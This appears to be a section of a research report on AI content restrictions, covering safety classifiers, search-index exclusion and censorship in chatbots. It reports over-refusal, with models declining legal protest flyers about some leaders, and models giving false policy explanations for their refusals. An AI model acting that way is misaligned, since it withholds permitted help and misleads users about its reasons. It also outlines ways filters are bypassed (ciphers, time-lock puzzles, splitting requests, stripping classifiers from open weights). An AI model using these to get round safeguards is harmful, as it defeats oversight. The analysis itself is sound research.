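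The system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's classifiers to trigger more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" while the company works to reduce false alarms. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

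OpenAI also uses classifiers that read a model's internal signals, but it put more effort into trained refusals for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures measure the models' own refusals, so they can't be compared with the classifier results above.

### What the proofs rule out

Testing can measure how often attackers succeed, but it can't rule out remaining flaws in a classifier. Some computer scientists have instead tried to prove that filters must fail, however good they are. Their proofs are valid for the systems they describe, but their relevance to real systems depends on how closely those systems match the proofs' assumptions.

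Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge a text by its meaning. Their main result about answers has three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, so is any coded version of it that the reader can decode.
2. The model can write its answer in any code that the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which codes the user can read.

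For any innocent-looking answer, there is some cipher that would turn a forbidden text into those words. The user might know that cipher, so a filter that must never make a mistake has to block the answer. The same argument applies to every other answer, so the filter must block either everything or nothing.

The second premise is only partly true, because working in code makes models less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that broke up requests and disguised answers. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The third premise is false for an exchange classifier, which also checks the request, including any code described in it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

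Classifiers that check requests and answers arguably face their own obstacle, because a request can contain a program and no general method can determine what every possible program will do. This follows from Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computing. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. But antivirus companies face much the same practical difficulty and have never fully solved it.

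The argument about harmless pieces is harder to rebut. It applies when somebody can divide a harmful product into parts with innocent uses, the user knows how to assemble them, and the filter judges each conversation separately. Malicious software often meets these conditions, since many of its components also appear in legitimate programs. A filter that sees only one component must either allow it or refuse ordinary programming work.

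Glukhov and colleagues concede that the second premise limits who can do this. A novice who doesn't know how the parts fit together is probably the person a weapons classifier most needs to stop. The third premise is also becoming less accurate. OpenAI's safeguards now handle context across conversations better, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps data from these models for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over several requests. Keeping the data weakens users' privacy, and neither company can see what a person asked the other.

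Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that a filter is usually much weaker than the model it guards. If it were equally capable, they point out, one could use the filter in place of the model. Their result for input filters assumes the following:

1. The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
2. The filter's developers can send the model test requests but cannot use its internal workings.
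3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are a cryptographic way to hide a message so that it is quick to lock but takes a long computation to open.
4. Harmless requests are varied enough for a locked message to pass as one of them.
5. The model opens the puzzle and follows the instructions inside.

If a harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, the filter cannot tell the request from a harmless one, and the model carries it out.

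The first premise describes real systems well, and most cryptographers accept the third. But the proof only shows that some model with the fifth property can exist, and Ball and colleagues call their own example's behaviour contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The second premise is false for Anthropic's probe, which reads Claude's internal signals, so the proof doesn't apply to the probe, though this doesn't show that the probe works.

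An output filter doesn't have to solve the puzzle, because the model has already done so. Ball and colleagues show that it can still fail, even if it has more computing power than the model. This result assumes a malicious model and a kind of harm that no efficient program can recognise. The assumption about harm fits Anthropic's weapons classifiers poorly, since a chemist can usually recognise instructions for making nerve gas. It is closer to the truth for one of their examples, a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

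*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) extends this line of work to systems that combine filters of limited power with training that makes bad answers less likely but never impossible. Most deployed systems fit that description. All these proofs concern guarantees, so they are consistent with a classifier that stops 95% of attacks. They give developers good reason not to promise that a filter will always work, but they don't show how often it will fail.

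### When somebody else runs the weights

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two newest versions still share the same underlying model. Fable has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos. The classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos.

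The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier with it, but anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out, with no retraining and hardly any skill. A probe is just as easy to remove because its score has no effect unless the surrounding software acts on it.

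## Exclusion from search and retrieval indexes

Whoever runs the search step can restrict an assistant's answers by keeping certain documents out of the results. This happens earlier than blocking by a classifier, which acts on text that a user or a model has already written. The excluded documents still exist, often at the same web address. Most of the evidence comes from search engines, because they were excluding documents long before AI assistants existed.

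### Five ways to make a document hard to find

A search engine answers a query from an index that its operator built beforehand. The software finds the entries that match and sorts them by how relevant they seem. Suppose an index holds five documents:

- **A:** a history of the My Lai massacre
- **B:** a 1970 newspaper interview with Peter Lund, an invented soldier who was there
- **C:** a journal article about the witnesses, which quotes Lund once
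- **D:** a guide to the trial records
- **E:** the website of Lund's carpentry business

A search for "Peter Lund" matches B, E and C, in that order. A search for "My Lai witnesses" matches C, B, A and D, but the first page shows only three results. An AI assistant answers the same question from the top three documents it is allowed to use. The table shows the effect of restricting document B.

| Restriction on B | First page for "Peter Lund" | First page for "My Lai witnesses" | Assistant's sources on the witnesses |
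|---|---|---|---|
| None | B, E, C | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Never indexed | E, C | C, A, D | C, A, D |
| Removed from the index | E, C | C, A, D | C, A, D |
| Hidden for searches on Lund's name | E, C | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Ranked last | E, C, B | C, A, D | C, A, D |
| Left off the assistant's list | B, E, C | C, B, A | C, A, D |

The second and third rows are identical, so a user can't tell from the results whether the operator deleted B or never had it. The operator can tell, and if it deleted B, it may also need to block B's address so that the next automatic update doesn't add B again.

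Hiding document B for certain queries leaves it in the index and adds a rule that applies when people type particular words. Those words can be names or ordinary terms. The health database POPLINE, for example, made its software ignore the word "abortion". Ranking B last works only if enough other documents match the query. It pushes B off the first page for the general query but not for a search for Lund's name, which few documents mention.

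The last restriction affects only the assistant, and site owners themselves may want it. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) describes a control that Google is introducing to let site owners opt out of its AI search features.

### Delisting under European data protection law

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices for an auction of Mario Costeja González's property over unpaid social security contributions. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders, but upheld his complaint against Google.

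The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the agency in *Google Spain* (2014). The resulting right applies to searches on a person's name, not to the page itself, because of how the Court distinguished the two. The newspaper's page reported one auction, while a search on a person's name gathers information about them from across the web into a single list, which an employer or neighbour could use to build a profile. The Court therefore treated the search engine's use of personal data as separate from the publisher's and potentially more intrusive. A publisher may also have a journalistic defence that a search engine lacks.

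Google must stop showing the link to people who search for the name. The page stays online, and the link can still appear in a search about 1998 property auctions. Document B gets the same treatment in the fourth row of the table.

Google makes the first decision on each request. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, it must delist links that are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". Google's *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report* adds that the company must consider whether the public has an interest in finding the information. This test fairly clearly favors delisting a link about a private person's old debt and keeping one about a politician's recent fraud conviction. A doctor's ten-year-old disciplinary record is harder to judge, because patients might reasonably want to know about it.

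Between May 2014 and May 2019, about 502,000 requesters asked Google to delist about 3.2 million web addresses. Google decided that 45% of them, or about 1.4 million, met the test for delisting. Private individuals submitted 84% of the addresses, politicians and government officials about 66,000, and other public figures about 75,000.

A small group used the right heavily. Search Engine Land reported, from Google's earlier figures, that the 1,000 most frequent requesters made 14.6% of the requests but obtained 20.8% of the delistings. Their success rate was therefore about 1.4 times the average (20.8 / 14.6). Many were law firms and reputation management agencies, which may have chosen stronger cases or argued them better.

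It took another lawsuit to decide where the right to be forgotten applied. At the time, according to Search Engine Land, Google delisted a link on all its European country sites, and on its other sites only for people searching from the requester's country. If a Spaniard won a request, someone in Berlin could still find the link on google.com, but someone in Madrid could not.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, demanded in 2015 that Google delist links worldwide. It argued that a right is incomplete if anyone can get round it by switching to another version of the site. Google replied that one country's regulator would then decide what the rest of the world could find, and that less liberal governments would want the same power.

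In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't require worldwide delisting. A search engine that has to delist a link must do so on its versions for all the member states. Where necessary, it must also prevent people in the EU from reaching the link through other versions, or at least seriously discourage them. The Court added that EU law doesn't forbid worldwide delisting, so a national authority may order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

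### Political filtering in search engines

European delisting starts with a request about particular links, whereas political filters in China apply to any query that contains certain words. *Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, compared these filters on eight search services and found more than 60,000 rules. The report calls a rule "hard" if it returns no results. A "soft" rule returns results only from approved sources, mostly state-approved news sites and government pages.

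Soft filtering is hard to notice because the user still gets a full page of links. The researchers detected it with queries that should always return results. They restricted each query to a foreign website unlikely to be on an approved list and added the words they wanted to test. If the search returned nothing, those words had triggered a filter. Software then removed parts of the text until only the trigger remained.

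Researchers tested 18,863 names of well-known people in October 2022. Of these, 1,054, or more than one in 18, were filtered by at least one service. For names that all three web search engines filtered softly, the researchers also checked which of 326 websites each engine still showed.

| Search engine | Names it filtered | Approved websites, of 326 tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sogou | 282 | 13 to 67, depending on the name |
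| Baidu | 219 | About 70 or 301, depending on the name |
| Microsoft Bing (in China) | 189 | 92 |

Bing filtered the fewest names, but the number of names or rules is a poor measure of how much a filter hides. Baidu had 559 soft rules containing the character 习 (Xi), the surname of China's leader, and many of them targeted particular nicknames or misspellings. Bing had one, which filtered every query containing the character, including searches for an actress named Xi Xue.

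Citizen Lab compared the breadth of the services' filtering by counting the web pages that contained each rule's trigger words. By this measure, Bing's filtering was slightly narrower than Baidu's overall but broader on politics and religion. Weibo, a social media platform, had the broadest filtering of the services compared, although Fox News wrongly reported that Bing restricted results the most. Page counts don't show how often people in China ran into each filter, and the services may have changed their rules since 2023.

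The government rarely gives companies a complete list of what to block. Batke and Edelson explain in *Service-Level Censorship* that companies mostly write their own lists, and that a company unsure of the limits may block anything that seems close to them. This could explain why Bing's rule is so broad. Citizen Lab suggests that companies prefer soft filtering partly because an empty page might send users to a competitor. Some Chinese chatbots also block subjects when they search the web.

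### Bing's missing suggestions in North America

A search engine can also discourage a query by omitting it from autosuggestions, the list of possible searches that appears under the search box as a person types. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) examined Bing's autosuggestions. Omitting a name from this list doesn't remove anything from the index, and a person who types the whole name can still search for it.

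In December 2021 the researchers collected 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters from popular Wikipedia articles. For each name, they typed all but the last letter into Bing, then the full name, then the full name with a space after it. When Bing never suggested a name, they counted it as censored only if Bing had recorded at least 35 searches for it in the region over the previous six months, because an obscure name might be missing for lack of interest.

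The largest group of omitted names was connected with pornography and other erotic material, and the second largest belonged to Chinese leaders, dissidents and other people who are politically sensitive in China. Bing omitted such names in the United States and Canada as well as in China, in both English and Chinese. Statistical tests ruled out chance as an explanation for the American results. The threshold of 35 was a judgement call. It makes omissions easier to detect in regions where more people use Bing, so the study can't rank the regions by how much Bing censored.

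China's laws might explain the omissions there, but Vice quotes Citizen Lab's conclusion that Microsoft had no legal reason for them in North America. Microsoft blamed human error, according to Thubron's *Report says Microsoft is censoring politically sensitive Chinese names in the US*. The company had given the same explanation in 2021, when Bing stopped showing images for "tank man", the protester photographed near Tiananmen Square, to users in the United States and elsewhere. An error could well produce this pattern if someone applied a list made for China too widely, but whatever the cause, it would still be a political restriction for the Canadian user.

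The filter also blocked too much, often removing names containing "Dick", including that of former US vice president Dick Cheney, presumably because of a rule about sexual content.

### What library assistants leave out

Ex Libris publishes a list of the categories of material that Primo Research Assistant excludes. Besides the news, retracted papers and four providers already mentioned, the assistant excludes subscription databases of abstracts that their owners have not opened to general searching, with three exceptions. It excludes content from Elsevier, JSTOR, DataCite and Condé Nast even when that content comes through another company's collection.

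These exclusions have different causes. Ex Libris leaves out poorly described records because the assistant writes its overview from abstracts and would have little text to use. The publishers' exclusions appear to depend on permission. Ex Libris says it will update the list regularly because some providers are still discussing AI tools with their stakeholders. The JSTOR and Elsevier exclusions are the last of the five kinds in the table, since their articles remain in the library's ordinary search.

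The news exclusion matters more for some subjects than others. A chemist probably loses little, but a student of the My Lai massacre loses the reports by the journalist Seymour Hersh that made it public in November 1969, and gets only what scholars later wrote about them.

Retracted papers are the easiest exclusion to defend, because an overview that relied on fabricated results would mislead students. But Ex Libris also excludes retraction notices, in which journals explain why they have withdrawn a paper. If a student asks why *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, the assistant can use neither the paper nor the notice, so it has to rely on later articles about the case. A warning label would let the assistant use the notice without treating the paper as sound. The exclusion also works only if somebody has marked the paper as retracted, and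 it doesn't affect articles that cite the paper's results as if they were still valid.

Librarians in Illinois who tried the assistant found further gaps. *Primo VE Research Assistant*, a webinar summary from the academic library consortium CARLI, notes that the assistant doesn't return a library's local collections. It also misses content from providers that don't contribute to the central index, such as EBSCO, unless another provider has supplied a record for the same item. The results may include articles that the library's users can't open and leave out ones that they can.

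CARLI's librarians thought that users would not understand these limits. One default label read "the 5 most relevant sources", although the software had ranked only the sources left after the exclusions. A library can change the label or explain the scope in its own guide, as the University of South Florida Libraries do in *AI Tools and Resources*. That guide mentions the missing newspapers and retracted documents but not the missing publishers, so a student who read it carefully would still expect JSTOR articles.

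### AI summaries withdrawn for certain queries

Google Search now includes AI-written text in AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary links, and in AI Mode, which answers questions in a chat. Google can withhold either one for certain queries without changing the index, and it has done so in three well-documented cases since late 2025.

In October 2025, people noticed that Google gave no AI Overview for questions about President Trump's mental decline. Lubin, writing for The Independent, searched "is trump in cognitive decline" and got a message that no overview was available, while the same query about former president Biden produced a summary. According to MobileSyrup, a Google spokesperson said the company's systems automatically determine when an AI response would be useful and are not fully consistent. Google also said that AI Mode may show only links for subjects such as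 current events. This could partly explain the difference, since Trump was in office and Biden was not, but Google gave no rule that anyone could check against the two queries.

The second case, in January 2026, concerned accuracy. Google removed its AI overviews for two questions about the normal range of liver blood tests after The Guardian reported that they gave numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found short excerpts from ordinary web pages in their place. Google said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), Google removed overviews for specific phrases, not for health searches in general. A patient who worded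 the question differently might therefore still have seen a similar overview.

In late October 2026, days before the US midterm elections, Google's AI Mode stopped telling Americans who had won the 2020 presidential election. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) describes screenshots in which it named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but referred people to the Federal Election Commission for 2020. Google attributed this to a "technical gap". Its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. This check had failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. Google fixed the presidential answers within about a day.

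Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guesses that AI Mode sent people elsewhere whenever the check failed. This fits the difference between "recent" and "older" elections and would be a reasonable precaution against false results on election night. But journalists who connected through Canada, Taiwan and several other countries got a direct answer, and Google did not explain why. Molloy notes that nobody outside the company can tell whether the omission was a fault or a decision.

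Withdrawing a summary withholds less from the reader than removing a document, because the ordinary links are still there. But it can still mislead. Trump has repeatedly claimed that the 2020 election was rigged, and giving plain answers for 2016 and 2024 but an evasive one for 2020 could suggest that the 2020 result was in doubt. Showing only links for all three elections would have avoided this, but would also have withheld two more correct answers.

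### How people get round an exclusion

The easiest way around an index exclusion is to use another index. The right to delisting applies to each search engine separately, so a link that Google has delisted may still appear on Bing until the person who requested the delisting asks Microsoft too. Likewise, a student using Primo can switch to the library's ordinary search.

However, different search engines sometimes use the same index. DuckDuckGo used Bing's suggestions, so it had the same political omissions, as did the Windows search box. People in China have even fewer alternatives because the national firewall blocks many foreign sites and domestic search engines have their own filters. An exclusion can therefore be quite effective in Beijing even if it would be only a small inconvenience in Toronto.

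Index exclusion mainly affects people who don't yet know that a document exists, because a reader who already knows where it is doesn't need an index. Costeja's notices remained at their old addresses, and a student with a citation can go straight to JSTOR. Some AI assistants can also open a web address that a user gives them, without a search.

A delisting may only need to keep casual searchers from finding something, even if determined ones still can. Costeja wanted to stop strangers from coming across an old debt when they looked up his name, and he had little reason to mind if a historian of Spanish property auctions found it. By contrast, a weapons recipe would still be dangerous if only a few determined people could find it, so excluding it from one index would achieve little.

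Unlike a search engine, an AI assistant may still give information that has been excluded from its index, because the model may have learned it in training. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports that on the day AI Mode would not name the winner, Google's separate Gemini app answered correctly and gave the electoral vote as 306 to 232. Gemini may have searched the web for the answer, but the result appears in so many documents that the model had almost certainly learned it in training anyway. A model may also have learned the claims of a famous retracted paper that Primo's index leaves out.

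A model is much less likely to reproduce information that appeared in only one or two training documents. If Peter Lund were real and had his interview delisted, an assistant asked about him would probably be unable to describe the interview without a search. It might also generate a false claim about him, which he could not have a search engine delist.

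## Transparency: finding out what was restricted and where

If a search engine delisted the interview with Peter Lund, the invented soldier, an assistant that used the engine could describe the My Lai witnesses without any sign that something was missing. A company can disclose that such a restriction exists, what the rule is, when it has affected a particular answer, and why the company adopted it.

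Companies often disclose only some of these. Ex Libris publishes its rule but not how the rule affects a particular search. Google gave a reason why AI Mode did not answer questions about the 2020 election, but outsiders could not check it.

### Why an evasive answer is hard to trace

Without disclosure, a reader has only the answer to go on, and different restrictions can produce the same answer. A student who asks a chatbot about My Lai might see any of these:

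| What the student sees | Restrictions that could cause it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| A vague or thin answer | Gap in the training data, unlearning, excluded sources, training to give partial answers | A weak model or a poor search |
| A polite refusal | Trained refusal, system prompt, a classifier that displays a stock sentence | A misread question |
| An error message | Input or output classifier | A software fault |
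| An answer that vanishes halfway | Output classifier | A lost connection |

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) call refusals and error messages "hard censorship" and answers that omit or play down key facts "soft censorship". They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official UN languages, and found censorship throughout. Soft censorship is harder to detect because the reader must already know what the answer should have included.

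Researchers who want to know where a restriction sits therefore need evidence beyond the answer itself.

### Reading the traffic of five chat services

One approach is to see how far an exchange gets before it stops. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five Chinese chat services this way in March 2025, as reported in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions. They asked each service every question five times in each of English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, with web search available.

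The researchers recorded the traffic between their own browser and each company's server. In a normal exchange, the question goes to the server, the service may search the web, and the answer comes back in pieces. Blocks interrupted this at three stages:

- **Input:** an error or a stock refusal came back before any search or answer.
- **Search:** the service began a search, and sometimes sent the results, but never started an answer.
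- **Output:** some or all of the answer reached the browser, and then the page hid it or replaced it with a message.

The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once in the five runs.

| Service (company) | English, of 80 | Simplified Chinese, of 80 | Traditional Chinese, of 80 | Total, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
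| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The traffic often differed from what the user saw. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the browser received an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page then displayed a message about a connection problem and a content security warning. DeepSeek's input blocks looked like ordinary refusals by the model, with no warning on the page, so only the traffic showed that a filter had acted first.

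Input blocks were very consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at input in all five runs. Baidu-Chat, the exception, had only one input block and usually stopped exchanges later. Output blocks were much less consistent. Counting each service separately, the services blocked 349 questions at output at least once, but only 29 of these in every run.

This difference is to be expected, because an input filter checks the same question each time, while an output filter checks a newly generated answer. DeepSeek blocked its own answers about China's leader fairly reliably because almost any correct answer contains Xi's name. Answers to other questions may or may not contain sensitive words, so a single test can easily miss an output filter. If a filter blocks the answers to a question half the time, one test has a 50% chance of missing it, but five tests have only about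 a 3% chance (0.5⁵).

The search results in the traffic also provide evidence about the index. Ablove and colleagues listed the ten websites that each service returned most often, 33 in all. Seven of them, including Wikipedia and The New York Times, are inaccessible from mainland China. The services could evidently find material that the national firewall blocks, so a filter that acted after the search often caused the missing answers.

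The user's location made no apparent difference, as input blocking was equally consistent in earlier trials from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The language of the question sometimes mattered. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed territory in English but usually answered them in Chinese.

This is strong evidence about where a block happened, but the method detects only blocks outside the model. It can't detect a trained refusal or a gap in the training data, because in both cases the traffic looks like an ordinary answer. Doubao's total of 14 could therefore mean that ByteDance restricts less than Baidu does, or that it trained its model to avoid the subjects, so the filter seldom has anything to catch. The method also depends on the services sending the browser more than the page displays, which a company could stop doing. All five services changed during 2025, so the counts describe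 only one week in March of that year.

### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

A reasoning model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal a restriction that traffic cannot. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 subjects, each the subject of at least one article that Chinese authorities had suppressed. The researchers sent the prompts through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025 and received both the reasoning and the final answer.

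Only 12 prompts produced no answer. DeepSeek returned an error message for four and an empty reply for eight. In another 72 cases, about 11% of the total, the reasoning used words from the prompt but the answer used none of them. In these cases, R1's reasoning apparently addressed the subject, but its answer was about something else.

For those 72 subjects, a complete gap in the training data is unlikely, since the model discussed them in its reasoning. But the comparison can't show whether DeepSeek trained R1 to change the subject or put a filter between the reasoning and the answer. Qiu and colleagues say DeepSeek's published description of the model doesn't settle this. The method also fails when there is no reasoning to compare, as in most of the stock political answers that Naseh and colleagues collected from R1.

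Matching words is a rough test, because an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the words in the prompt. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics produced a mismatch, but that is a small sample. Even if R1 changed the subject 11% of the time on every topic, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of no mismatches in 20 tries (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.1).

A second test looked for subtler omissions. The researchers gave R1's reasoning to the underlying DeepSeek-V3 model and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Compared with V3's replies, R1's answers more often lacked words such as "government", "objective" and "transparency", and more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weaker evidence than the 72 mismatches because V3 received only the reasoning, so it may sometimes have reviewed that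 text instead of answering the original question. That could explain why the most common missing word was one for "review" or "comment". V3 also has its own political restrictions.

### Separating training data from deliberate limits

Even when a restriction is clearly inside a model, the developer may not have chosen it. A model trained on Chinese web pages learns from text that censors have already filtered, so it could avoid a subject simply because its training data contains little about it.

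Pan and Xu tried to separate this from deliberate limits by comparing models and languages. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. They took the subjects from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. The results for questions in Chinese were:

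| Model | Year tested | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five models from OpenAI and Meta | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

They also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that missed the key facts. The rate ranged from about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and from 6% to 10% for the others. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than some of the American models, so the gap comes from DeepSeek and Ernie Bot. Some of these answers avoided the subject, some disputed the question, and some were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect a restriction.

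If censored training data fully explained the refusals, Chinese models should refuse far less in English, where they were trained on much more uncensored text. The models did refuse somewhat less in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models answering in the same language. This suggests that the Chinese developers added limits of their own.

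The second step tests whether the Chinese companies had weaker models or different customers, explanations that should apply to all questions about China. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, including requests for information about Xi Jinping, the law on domestic violence and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these far less often, and the gap with the American models shrank.

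Pan and Xu describe their study as observational and say it doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the four Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins could also explain the difference. What a model learns in Chinese can also affect its answers in English, which weakens the language comparison. The comparison is good evidence that training data is not the whole cause, but it can't measure how much each cause contributes.

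The design also doesn't show whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter. Pan and Xu used the companies' developer APIs, but filters can also act on API requests, as Qiu and colleagues found when they received error messages from DeepSeek's filter. Only two of the nine models date from 2025, so the figures mostly describe the first Chinese chatbots.

Some refusals were probably unintended. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest the cause may be nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tourist would probably have assumed the refusal was a technical fault.

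### Following state media from corpus to answer

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for the bias a model learns from text that has survived deletion, alteration and self-censorship. They built a program that distinguishes such Chinese text from uncensored text with 91% accuracy, and they found evidence of the bias in every model they evaluated. That accuracy is high enough to detect a tendency across many answers, but it is a poor basis for judging a single answer.

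Governments also add text of their own to the web. To show how it reaches users, a researcher has to connect a corpus that outsiders can read to commercial models whose corpora they can't. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), did this in six studies:

1. They searched CulturaX, a public training corpus, for text that closely overlapped with news that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted through an official app. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.
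2. They gave five commercial models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, so they had probably seen them in training.
3. They trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on additional Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web pages had weaker effects.
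4. They asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that judges could not tell which was which. Human judges found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.
5. They repeated the comparison with questions that real users had asked, and got similar results.
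6. They extended it to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English.

Only the third study changes the training data and observes the effect, so the causal claim depends heavily on it. Llama 2's earlier training data contained very little Chinese text, and the scripted news came near the end of its training, when new text probably has more influence. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into a far larger corpus. The fourth and fifth studies involve real products, but people who write in Chinese might describe China more favourably for reasons unrelated to the state. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.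 Their argument seems reasonable, though the size of the effect in any particular product remains unknown.

Waight and colleagues ran these tests between November 2023 and February 2025, on models that are now old. On a companion website, they have repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with newer models, and the main results held. The newer models completed the state-media phrases considerably more often than the old ones, and all of them still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

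This kind of influence is hard for any disclosure rule to cover, because OpenAI and Anthropic may not have made a decision to disclose. A student who asks in Chinese about the Communist Party gets a different answer from one who asks in English, even if neither company has a policy on the subject.

### American models and foreign leaders

The same uncertainty about causes affects a test of whether models will help people criticise their rulers. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten commercial models, most of them American, though DeepSeek was among the developers. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), found that the models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about governments and leaders in countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for freer countries. *Chilling Political Dissent*, from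 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, dates the queries to March 2026. All of them were sent from Australia, where such flyers are legal.

The averages conceal large differences between models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports some of the results for requests that the Board made five times per leader:

| Model | Refused to write a protest flyer | Wrote every flyer |
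|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman and Thailand's king: 5 of 5 each | Donald Trump, King Charles |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Xi: 3 of 5; bin Salman and Thailand's king: 4 of 5 each; Cambodia's king: 5 of 5 | Not reported |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Xi, Thailand's king and Cambodia's king: 5 of 5 each | Trump, King Charles, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the leaders of Japan, Chile and Taiwan |
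| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | None | All |

Five requests per leader is a small sample, but some of the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Sonnet 4 refused five of the ten requests to criticise Xi or Trump, and all five refusals concerned the same leader. If it had been equally willing to criticise both, five refusals would all have fallen on one leader less than 1% of the time (2 in 252).

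The Board says it can't determine the cause. Biased training data, refusal training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Only one of the two Gemini models refused, so a company-wide rule at Google seems unlikely. Llama 4 Maverick criticised Erdoğan freely, although Turkey is one of the countries the Board classes as restrictive, so the refusals don't simply follow local law. Some models mentioned the danger to protesters, which suggests that ordinary safety training may have taught them to treat a protest in Thailand as riskier than one in London. Such training would be well-meant, but it would give the least help to critics of the harshest governments.

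The models' explanations for their refusals were little use. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote flyers against Trump or King Charles without mentioning such a policy. The Board found no sign that these policies existed. A model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may not describe what caused the refusal. A refusal with a confident reason can therefore be less transparent than one with no reason, because it can give the user a false rule.

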